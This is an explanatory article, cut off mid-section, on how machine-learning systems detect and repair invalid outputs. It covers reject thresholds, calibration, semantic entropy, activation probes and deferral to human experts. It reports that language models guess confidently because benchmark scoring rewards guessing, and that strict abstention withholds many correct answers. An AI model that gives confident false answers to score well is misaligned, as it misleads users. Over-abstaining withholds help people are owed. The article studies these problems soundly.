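# Detecting and correcting invalid predictions through interaction between machine-learning systems and their users

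## What an invalid prediction is and when it can be caught

Machine-learning systems such as spam filters, speech recognisers, diagnostic tools and chat assistants produce their outputs from patterns in example data rather than from rules written by a programmer, and all of them are sometimes wrong. Before release, engineers can count these errors by testing the system on cases whose right answers they already have. Once the system is in use, they do not have those answers, and often nothing distinguishes a wrong output from a right one. Researchers in statistics, machine learning and interface design have therefore developed methods for finding invalid outputs during use and for repairing them with users' help.

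In machine learning, a prediction, or output, is whatever the system produces for a request, whether a label, a number, a text answer or a proposed action. It need not concern the future. A prediction is invalid if it is false or does not do what the user asked for.

### False, misdirected and uncheckable outputs

Suppose a user asks an assistant when a company was founded. The assistant says 1987, but the commercial register lists 1978. The answer is false, and anyone can confirm this by checking the register.

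Suppose a user asks by voice for flights to San José, meaning the capital of Costa Rica, and receives an accurate timetable for San Jose in California. The timetable is invalid only because it doesn't match what the user wanted, which the system cannot observe directly. Skantze, in a thesis on spoken dialogue systems, writes that such a system can only form hypotheses about what the user is saying. Typed input removes doubt about which words the user chose but does little to show what the user meant by them.

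Some outputs cannot be checked when they are produced. When a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to repay a ten-year loan, the evidence that would confirm or refute the rating does not exist yet. In other cases the evidence exists, but the user lacks the knowledge to judge it. Google PAIR's *Errors + graceful failure*, a worksheet for designers of AI products, defines a "background error" as one in which the system is not working correctly but neither the user nor the system registers an error. Its example is a search engine that returns an incorrect result to a user who cannot tell that it is wrong.

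An uncheckable output can still be valid, and the loan rating may well turn out right. But when an invalid output is uncheckable, it can remain in use for a long time. It also distorts the statistics, because a team that estimates its error rate from complaints will count none of these cases.

Users also sometimes object to valid outputs. The same worksheet describes "context" errors, in which the system works as its designers intended but the user perceives an error, for instance because the system doesn't behave as the user expects. Some of these outputs are invalid by the definition above because they did not do what the user asked, while others are valid but the user misjudged them. A user's objection is therefore evidence, but not proof, that an output is invalid.

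### One request from input to lasting change

In an invented example, an employee types "Move my meeting with Lena to Thursday" to an office assistant. The input is this sentence together with the employee's calendar, which contains meetings with two people called Lena. The model's output is a proposed action, which is to move the meeting with Lena Hoffmann to Thursday at ten. The system also computes a confidence score, a number for how likely the output is to be right, of 0.86. The designers have set a threshold of 0.80. If the score were below the threshold, the assistant would hold the action back and ask the employee to confirm it, or pass the request to a colleague. Because the score is above the threshold, the assistant moves the meeting and sends Hoffmann a new invitation.

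The employee meant Lena Okafor. If the employee notices the mistake, she may press "undo", write "the other Lena", or open the calendar and fix both entries by hand, in which case the assistant receives no message. If she writes back, the assistant makes the repair for this one request by restoring Hoffmann's meeting, moving Okafor's and withdrawing the mistaken invitation.

A lasting change affects later requests. The developers may have built the assistant to store a note that this employee usually means Okafor, or they may collect her correction with thousands of others and retrain the model on them. Apple's guidance for app developers follows a similar sequence, from anticipating mistakes to helping people handle them and then learning from them. Apple cautions that this learning can sometimes make an app unpredictable. A stored note about Okafor, for example, will mislead the assistant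 when the employee does mean Hoffmann.

An invalid prediction can be handled before or after delivery, the moment when the assistant displays an answer or carries out an action. Before delivery, the system can only anticipate the problem, by estimating that an output is invalid and acting on that estimate. Any remedy after delivery is correction. A request for confirmation counts as anticipation even though it involves the user, because the assistant has not yet done anything she would have to undo. Researchers on spoken dialogue make a similar distinction between early detection, in which the system inspects the speech recogniser's result before acting on it, and late detection, in which it works from the user's response to a misunderstanding, sometimes several turns later.

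### What information each side has

Before delivering a prediction, the system has the input and the model's internal state, which includes its intermediate computations and the lasting effects of training and earlier corrections. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can abstain from answering, formulates the problem in a way that shows why this information cannot give certainty. If h(x) is the model's prediction on an input x and h\*(x) is the true answer, a perfect detector would compute the distance between the two and reject the prediction whenever that distance exceeded a tolerance. The tolerance is usually zero for labels, but it can be larger for numerical predictions so that small errors pass. Nobody has h\*, however, and an engineer who did could use it instead of the model. Every working detector therefore has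 to approximate the perfect one from indirect signs.

Those signs point to one of two conditions, which the survey calls ambiguity and novelty. An input is ambiguous when the model cannot recover the right answer from its features, and novel when it is too unlike anything in the training data. Novel inputs can come from a broken sensor, an attacker trying to mislead the model, or a situation that the training set did not include. A detector that filters inputs before they reach the model, reading only the input, can recognise novelty. It has little information for recognising ambiguity, because it would have to reproduce the model's behaviour without access to the model. Detectors of ambiguity therefore normally also use the model's output or confidence score.

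The two Lenas are a case of ambiguity, because nothing in the employee's sentence or calendar establishes which one she meant. More training data often makes a model more accurate, but as Hendrickx and colleagues point out, it does not help when the input lacks the feature that decides the answer. More examples might improve the model's guess here, but it would still be guessing, whereas the employee can say which Lena she meant in three words.

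After delivering a prediction, the system can draw on the user's reaction and on the consequences, such as an objection, an undo, a puzzled reply from Hoffmann, or Okafor sitting alone in a meeting room at the old time. Sometimes only this kind of information can reveal the error. *Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2021), a survey of cooperation between people and AI systems, discusses "blind spots", systematic errors that arise because the simulated world in which developers trained an agent differs from the real one. The agent may never have encountered the aspect of the world that causes the error, so its internal state may contain no sign of a problem. In the work the survey describes, researchers compared the agent's actions with human demonstrations and used the mismatches as labels to train a model of the blind spots.

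Those labels were noisy, and reactions from ordinary users are likely to be noisier, since users object to some valid outputs and let many invalid ones pass. The reactions also come too late to prevent the error, since Hoffmann already has her invitation by the time the employee writes "the other Lena". Correction can still improve what the system anticipates next time, because anything it retains from this exchange becomes part of its internal state when the next request arrives.

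### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of mistake

A confidence score has no effect without a rule for acting on it. For classifiers, which choose among a fixed set of labels, the classic rule is to reject the output if the probability of the most likely label is below a threshold. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives the threshold as 1 − λ and says the rule is usually called Chow's rule, after the engineer C. K. Chow.

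Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and holding an output back has a loss of λ. If the most likely label has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. Holding back therefore has the lower expected loss when 1 − p is greater than λ, which is the same as p being less than 1 − λ. If the loss from holding back is a fifth of the loss from an error, λ is 0.2 and the threshold for p is 0.80.

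The office assistant had this setting. Its score for the Hoffmann meeting was 0.86, so going ahead had an expected loss of 0.14, compared with 0.20 for asking. The assistant correctly followed the rule and went ahead, but the output was still invalid. Even if the scores are well calibrated, meaning stated confidence matches actual accuracy, 14 in every 100 outputs with a score of 0.86 will be wrong.

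A missed error is an invalid output that clears the threshold, and a false flag is a valid output that the system holds back. Raising the threshold may reduce missed errors and never adds any, but it may add false flags. Lowering it has the reverse effect. A score that separates valid from invalid outputs more sharply can reduce both.

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are invalid, and neither the assistant nor its users have labels showing which. At some threshold, the assistant holds back 150 outputs, of which 60 are invalid.

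| | Held back | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 60 (caught) | 40 (missed errors) | 100 |
| Valid | 90 (false flags) | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

With this score, the assistant caught 60 invalid outputs among the 150 it held back. Holding back 150 at random would have caught about 15. Most of its flags are still false, because valid outputs outnumber invalid ones by nine to one. The extreme settings are useless in practice, since holding back every output would avoid missed errors only by providing no service, and holding back none would deliver all 100 invalid outputs.

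Nobody in the example knows every number in the table. The team that runs the assistant sees only the bottom row, 150 outputs held and 850 delivered. If people then check the 150, they will find the 60 errors among them. The other 40 errors are among the 850 outputs that cleared the threshold, and they go undetected until a user reacts, a consequence comes to light or someone audits a sample. These 40 are left for correction after delivery, which begins without the team knowing how many there are.

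### Origins

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer goes back to optical character recognition. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) dealt with printed characters corrupted by wear and electrical noise. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and derived a design with one channel for each character and an additional channel for rejection. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) established a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate in the optimum system. The error rate follows directly from the reject function, which describes how the share of rejected cases changes with the threshold, so in principle an operator could work out how often the machine errs without knowing a single right answer. But this result applies to the optimum system, and *The Data Replication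 Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) objects that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the class probabilities, which are usually unknown in real problems. Later work by Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates of those probabilities are significantly wrong.

Two later lines of research involved the user. In active learning, the system chooses the examples for which it requests a label. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) had a classifier score unlabelled news headlines, obtained labels for the four it was least certain about, retrained it and repeated the cycle 249 times. Because the headlines had no labels, the method relied on the classifier's own uncertainty to guess where it was going wrong. This reduced the number of labels needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to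 500, but the labels came from the news agency's own keywords rather than from a person, who might tire of answering. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a study in which participants who taught a robot found its constant questions annoying, and some stopped paying attention to what they were teaching. In interactive machine learning, the user takes the initiative. Fails and Olsen, who introduced the term to research on human-computer interaction in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), built a tool called Crayons in which users marked parts of an image as foreground or background with brushstrokes, immediately saw how the classifier divided the whole image, and painted over the places where it had failed. Most users told the researchers that they were looking for the parts that the classifier had got wrong. They could see these errors in the image, for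 example at the edge of a hand, whereas a wrong founding year in a fluent sentence has no comparable visible sign.

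## Estimating whether an output is wrong before anyone relies on it

Some invalid outputs look valid, so a system needs other evidence to identify and withhold them. Researchers have looked for this evidence in the probability a model assigns to its own answer, the agreement between several answers to the same question, the model's internal activations, and people's judgement of the words that drive its predictions. Each method produces a number for every output. The number's usefulness depends on how well it separates invalid outputs from valid ones and on whether people can read it literally as a probability.

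### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

In selective prediction, a system answers only when the estimated chance of error is low enough and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of requests it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The detector in the earlier example flags 150 of 1,000 outputs, and 60 of the 150 are invalid. The system delivers the other 850, so coverage is 85%. Those 850 include the remaining 40 of the 100 invalid outputs, so selective risk is 40/850, or 4.7%. Without the detector, coverage would be 100% and selective risk 10%.

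To reach the lower risk, the system also withholds 90 valid answers from users, and a report that gives only the risk omits this loss. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), a paper on how to score abstention, illustrates this with two models that both reach an accuracy of 0.85. One abstains on 5% of questions and the other on 40%, but current leaderboards do not show this difference.

Both figures change with the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under a curve that plots caught errors against false flags. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen invalid output gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen valid one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Another common figure is the share of invalid outputs a detector catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the valid ones. The detector in the example flags 90 of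 900 valid outputs (10%) and catches 60% of the invalid ones.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For example, a calibrated weather forecaster sees rain on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of it. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error, which groups outputs into bins by confidence and averages the gap between average confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving larger bins more weight.

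A score can be calibrated and still be useless for detecting invalid outputs. If the system in the example attached 0.90 to every output, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 900 of the 1,000 are valid, but no threshold would separate valid from invalid outputs. A score can also rank outputs well while its values are all too high. Engineers can correct the values with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to probabilities on cases with known answers. The curve normally rises throughout, so it changes the values but not the ranking, and the AUC stays the same. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) accordingly treats learning an informative score, calibrating it and applying a threshold as distinct operations.

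### The model's own top probability

The oldest estimate, which Chow's rule uses, is the confidence score. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The confidence score is the largest of these probabilities. It requires no extra computation, because the model already computes it to answer.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but this value is tiny for long answers, whether or not they are true. Researchers therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities. Perplexity, a common form of this average, is low when the model gave each token a high probability.

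These probabilities apply to a particular wording. "1987", "It was founded in 1987" and "The founding year is 1987" make the same claim but split the probability among them, so a low value may reflect only that the claim can be worded in many ways.

Training can also make these probabilities less well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, when it learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, when developers rewarded preferred responses.

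### Disagreement between repeated answers

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so one question can produce different answers on different runs. Semantic entropy uses this variation and ignores wording. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, credit the method to Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024). The system takes a question, samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes how widely the answers spread over the groups:

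H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and the natural logarithm gives a result in units called nats.

Suppose the system asks ten times when a company was founded. Seven answers mean 1987, two mean 1978 and one means 1979. The first group contributes −0.7 × ln 0.7, or about 0.25, the second 0.32 and the third 0.23, for a total entropy of about 0.80 nats. If all ten answers agree, their single group has a share of 1 and the entropy is 0, because ln 1 is 0, even if each answer is worded differently. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats.

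In the earlier example, the commercial register lists 1978, so the majority answer is false and the score of 0.80 is a useful warning. But the calculation doesn't use the register, so ten answers of 1987 would score 0 even though all of them are false.

The method needs no labelled examples or access to the model's internal state, but generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and comparing their meanings takes more. Kossen and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation by training a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state, with some loss of accuracy.

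The performance of these estimates varies a good deal between sets of questions. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) compares several estimates on six sets, where the AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.74 for its semantic baseline and from 0.50 to 0.70 for perplexity. An AUC of 0.44 means that the estimate ranked valid answers as riskier than invalid ones slightly more often than the reverse. Obeso and colleagues obtained 0.81 for semantic entropy on short trivia questions. Because results vary this much, a team can't assume that a published figure will hold for its own model and users' questions.

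### Probes that read internal activations

A language model represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. It can run while the model is writing and doesn't require the model to generate a second answer, but someone has to train it on labelled examples.

Obeso and colleagues built such examples for long answers, which can mix true and false details. They started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for factual information, and added roughly ten times as many prompts, including requests for biographies, citations and accounts of court cases. Several open language models answered them at length. Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial language model with access to web search, then identified the entities in each answer, such as names, dates and citations, searched for evidence, and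 labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as fabricated.

The probe computes, for each token i,

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

where hᵢ is the token's hidden state at a layer about 95% of the way through the model, w and b are weights learned from the labels, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result is an estimated probability that the token belongs to a fabricated entity. An entity takes the highest score of any of its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A stronger version adds low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights in the earlier layers, which the researchers train together with the probe.

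The following results are for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

| Estimate | AUC, long answers | Fabricated entities caught at 10% false flags, long answers | AUC, short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

If these catch rates held for the 1,000 outputs in the running example, semantic entropy would reduce selective risk from 10% to 7.0%, the linear probe to 4.1% and the probe with adapters to 3.3%. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on about 25,000 labelled samples, while semantic entropy uses no labels and had to be adapted to long answers. On mathematics problems with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy and the linear probe scored almost the same, at 0.852 and 0.845.

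Errors in the labels limit how far these numbers can be trusted. A human annotator who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels in 84% of cases. In a separate test, the labelling procedure found 729 (80.6%) of 904 errors planted in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. The same procedure labelled the long-answer test data, so an AUC of 0.90 measures agreement with imperfect labels.

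The team also used the probe to make the model abstain. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the system stopped writing and replied "I don't know" as soon as any token's score exceeded a threshold. Without this monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. Lower thresholds raised the accuracy of the answers it still gave. But Obeso and colleagues report that reducing fabrication meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, and they judge the approach impractical for users who expect both accuracy and help.

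A linear probe leaves the model's answers unchanged, but adapters alter the model they monitor. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a training penalty for departing from the original model kept this side effect small, and the AUC stayed at 0.89. Customers of a commercial model usually cannot read its activations, but they could pass its text through an open model with a probe, since probes trained on one model typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUC on text from another. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because the smaller model lacks the knowledge to check it.

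### Detectors built from people's judgement of features

An earlier approach used people to find out what a model had learned wrongly. In *When and Why does a Model Fail?*, Liu, Guo and Mahmud (2021) studied a classifier that labels short texts as positive, negative or neutral. They removed one word at a time from the training texts and recorded the change in the classifier's probabilities. The average change across all texts containing a word showed how strongly that word influenced predictions and in which direction.

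The researchers took the 2,000 words that most strongly pushed the classifier's predictions towards positive or negative. They showed each word, with a dictionary definition, to five native English speakers and asked whether the direction made sense. This took about an hour and yielded usable verdicts on 1,725 words. The classifier had learned 161 of these wrongly. For instance, it treated "netflix" as negative and "panera", a restaurant chain, as positive.

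To calculate an error score for a new text, the detector adds up the contributions of the wrongly learned words to the prediction and divides by the total of all contributions that favour the predicted label. The classifier labelled "Panera gives me diarrhea" as positive. The wrongly learned word "Panera" contributed 0.576 and "gives" contributed 0.046, so the error score is 0.576/0.622, or 0.926. "Panera is good" scores 0.502 because "good" legitimately supports the same label. The detector would still wrongly flag it at every threshold the researchers tested, since the highest was 0.4.

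Of the 100 predictions the method ranked as most suspicious, 82% were wrong, compared with 71% of the 100 with the lowest classifier probabilities. Among the top 400, the two methods were almost equal, at 69.8% and 69.2%. Flagging predictions at random would already have been correct about 54% of the time, because the classifier was right only 46.3% of the time. The method also cannot detect errors in texts that contain none of the 161 words. Its advantage was in finding errors made with high confidence. At the strictest threshold, about 40% of the errors it detected had a top probability above 0.7, so a confidence threshold would probably have missed them.

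### Scoring that rewards guessing

Language models often give a specific false answer when "I don't know" would be better. Kalai and colleagues trace these errors first to pretraining and then to how developers score models.

The first part of their argument connects writing with error detection. Take a test set in which half the texts are valid and half are errors drawn at random, and use the model itself as the detector, accepting a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The authors prove that

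err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own outputs that are errors, errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of the test set it misclassifies, |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ is a gap in calibration that should be small after pretraining. For a person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the model's probabilities do not separate true birthdays from false ones, the model will also produce false birthdays. For arbitrary facts of this kind, the authors show that the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong.

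Later training could teach the model to abstain in these cases, but most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. In a review of ten influential benchmarks, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. The instructions give a confidence threshold t. A correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the scoring rewards following Chow's rule. A wrong answer loses 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

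Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this incentive on four commercial models using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They added a disagreement check, in which the model answers each question twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they conflict. Approximate coverage and selective risk can be calculated from the two published scores, one with a penalty for errors and one without.

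| Model | Accuracy over all questions, without → with check | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 99% → 70% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 93% → 56% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 96% → 51% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 67% → 54% | 45% → 37% |

The check made every model's answers more reliable but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would reject the check. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved the score at every penalty they tried, including zero. For the zero penalty, they replaced abstaining with choosing the better answer.

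*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about scoring but adds another cause. During training, developers often reward models according to human ratings, and raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Better benchmarks would not change that preference. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that always states one differs from ordinary use. Their experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise a useful check, but it does not measure how much deployed models guess because developers pursued such scores.

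Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer may also have little effect. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) tested vision-language models, which process images as well as text, by telling them to answer only above 25% confidence or only above 80%, with matching penalties. On synthetic text, raising the threshold from 25% to 80% reduced coverage, the share of cases a model answered, from 100% to 99.8% for one version of the open model InternVL3.5 and from 99.2% to 98.4% for a larger version. The four commercial models in the SimpleQA test did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than never answering.

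Changing the reward during training has a larger effect. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a correct answer and an expression of uncertainty both earned 1 point, and a wrong answer earned 0. After this training, the open model Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in the PopQA set. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, which still left about six in ten answers wrong. A model that never answered would also have earned full marks under this rule, but Qwen3-8B abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce wrong answers without severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

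OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. This is true of a system that abstains whenever it might be wrong. But to avoid withholding most of its correct answers too, the system needs an estimate that distinguishes them from wrong ones. The experiments with probes and repeated answers show that systems relying on current estimates still withhold correct answers when they try to avoid errors.

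### Calibration of recent commercial models

Many companies do not disclose token probabilities, so researchers ask models to state their confidence in words or numbers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put each of 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times, asking for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. Some questions required mental simulation or exact calculation. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts nobody could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

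The test used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and random guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103, and GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard setting. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guessing baseline. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's most recent models in the test.

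The Brier score mixes calibration with other qualities, and accuracy alone can improve it. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, it would have scored about 0.143, and its actual confidence statements improved on that by 0.040. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, answered only 70.5% correctly but scored 0.105. This was an improvement of 0.103 over the 0.208 that a constant confidence of 70.5% would have scored. The volunteer's confidence therefore carried more information about which answers were wrong, although one volunteer is not enough to represent people in general.

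Models also have trouble recognising contradictory evidence. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) uses inputs in which different media, such as sound and picture, conflict. On the most conflicting inputs, human annotators abstained in about 98% of cases, while no model abstained in more than 82%. Several models also abstained too often when the evidence was sufficient, so making models more cautious overall would not have fixed the problem.

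The newest models in these tests date from early 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. Greater accuracy would not by itself show that the newer models are better calibrated, because ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration diverged substantially across model families.

### Where the estimates break

Estimates based on uncertainty work best when the model's wrong answers vary each time it is asked. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and received three different wrong dates. Because each answer has a different meaning, the semantic entropy is 1.10 nats, the maximum for three samples, and any sensible threshold would flag them. If the training data repeat a popular misconception, however, the model may give the same false answer every time, with high probability. The entropy would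 then be zero, and the detector would miss the error.

Probes can catch some of these confident errors because their labels come from outside the model, but which errors they catch depends on what the labels cover. Obeso and colleagues label fabricated entities, and they name false relations between real entities as a central limitation of their method. For example, a sentence may connect a real judge with a real case she never heard.

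Distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on, can produce new errors and weaken the detector at the same time. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in the training data and that some models may answer wrongly. Obeso and colleagues found that detector probes trained only on short trivia answers stayed about 0.10 AUC behind on long answers, however many short examples they added. The shift from text about entities to mathematics did less harm, and the probe with adapters still reached an AUC of 0.875 on Llama-3.3-70B.

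Selective risk can rise even when a detector's catch rate and false-flag rate stay the same. Suppose new kinds of request double the invalid outputs in the running example from 100 to 200 per 1,000. The detector still catches 60% of the invalid outputs (120) and flags 10% of the 800 valid ones (80). The system now delivers 800 outputs, 80 of them wrong, so selective risk has risen from 4.7% to 10%. Without further checking, the team sees only that the number of flags has risen from 150 to 200. A calibration curve fitted to the old cases would also go out of date, and the team would need fresh labelled cases to notice.

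Errors about what the user meant are even harder to detect, because the output can pass every factual check. A web search would confirm every departure time in the timetable for San Jose in California, although the user wanted to fly to Costa Rica. Repeated sampling sometimes helps. If the office assistant chose Lena Hoffmann in six runs out of ten and Lena Okafor in four, the entropy would be 0.67 nats, and the assistant would have reason to ask which Lena the user meant. If it chose Hoffmann every time, perhaps because she appears more often in the calendar, the entropy would be 0 even if the user meant Okafor. Disagreement between runs can also be harmless, since a request for a good restaurant has many valid answers. Uncertainty estimates can get worse on questions with several right answers, according to work by Yang and colleagues (2025) cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues.

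## Deciding which outputs a person should check

A system may estimate accurately how likely each output is to be wrong, but its operators still have to choose which outputs a person should check. Each check takes time, and the person may be wrong too.

### When a check is worth its cost

Chow's rule compares the expected loss from an error with the loss from holding an output back. The same comparison gives a threshold for checking. Suppose an undetected error causes a loss of 20 units, a check causes a loss of 1, and the checker repairs every error. If an output has a chance e of being wrong, the expected loss is 20e without a check and 1 with one. Checking gives the smaller loss when 20e is greater than 1, so people should check outputs with a chance of error above 5%.

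If the checker catches only 80% of errors, the expected cost of checking an output is 1 + 4e, where e is the probability that the output is wrong. This is less than 20e, the expected cost of not checking, when e is above 1/16, or 6.25%. In general, the threshold is the cost of a check divided by the product of the error cost and the catch rate, so a less reliable checker should be given fewer outputs. The threshold also rises if the checker spoils valid outputs. Wrongly changing 1% of them, at a cost of 20 each, would raise it from 6.25% to 7.4%.

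The total costs below are for the running example, in which the detector flags 150 of 1,000 outputs and catches 60 of the 100 invalid ones.

| Policy | Checker catches all errors | Checker catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Check all 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Check the 150 flagged | 950 | 1,190 |

With a perfect checker, using the detector saves only 50 units compared with checking everything, because 4.7% of the unflagged outputs are wrong, just below the 5% threshold. If an error cost 25 units instead of 20, the threshold would be 4% and checking all 1,000 outputs would be cheaper.

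### Comparing the system with the person

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every check and uses no information about who does the checking. But a person may be more accurate on some cases than on others. Madras and colleagues (2018) introduced learning to defer, in which a system learns both to answer and to decide when a person should answer instead. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed a widely used way to train such a system.

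Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. For an input x with true label y, the model predicts h(x) and the person predicts m. A second component, r(x), is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers itself. The loss is the expected share of wrong final answers:

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y}]

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is lowest when the system defers if

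P(m = y | x) ≥ maxₖ P(y = k | x)

The rule compares the person's chance of being right on this case with the probability of the most likely label. It does not use overall accuracy, so the party that is less accurate overall should sometimes decide. In an invented example, a model and a clerk each sort the same 1,000 insurance claims by type.

| Claims | Model right | Clerk right |
|---|---|---|
| 900 typed | 864 (96%) | 801 (89%) |
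| 100 handwritten | 56 (56%) | 80 (80%) |
| All 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 881 (88%) |

The clerk is less accurate than the model overall but should decide the handwritten claims. Deferring those 100 claims to the clerk gives 944 right answers, more than the clerk or the model achieves alone. If the clerk read only half of the handwritten claims correctly, the model should decide them instead. The model's confidence would be the same in both cases, so a threshold on confidence alone could not distinguish them.

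To train such a system, developers need cases with both the true label and the person's answer. The loss they want to reduce counts mistakes. Training usually reduces a loss through small changes to a model's weights, but a small change usually leaves this count the same, and the count jumps when an answer changes. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out that minimising it directly is computationally intractable for most types of model. Researchers therefore train with a surrogate, a smoother loss that should lead to the same decisions.

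Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate gives the model one score for each label and an additional score for deferring. A softmax turns the scores into shares s. The loss for one training case is

−ln s_y − 1{m = y} · ln s_defer

The first term raises the share of the true label, and the second raises the share for deferring, but only if the person was right. If label k has probability pₖ and the person is right with probability q, the average loss is lowest when sₖ = pₖ/(1 + q) and s_defer = q/(1 + q). All the shares have the same divisor, so deferring has the largest share exactly when q is greater than every pₖ, as the rule requires. For a handwritten claim with a top label probability of 0.56 and q = 0.80, the shares are 0.31 for the label and 0.44 for deferring.

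This calculation assumes that the model can produce any combination of shares for any input. Real models are more limited, so Mao and colleagues also study a property called realizable H-consistency. A surrogate has this property if, whenever some model of the chosen type could avoid all loss by answering and deferring correctly, training with the surrogate leads to such a model. Mozannar and colleagues showed in 2023 that Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate lacks it. Mao and colleagues construct surrogates that have it for systems with several experts, where the loss from deferring can include an expert's fee as well as the expert's errors. These guarantees assume ideal training with unlimited data, and they do not cover an expert whose accuracy changes after training.

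### Experts who tire, queue up or leave

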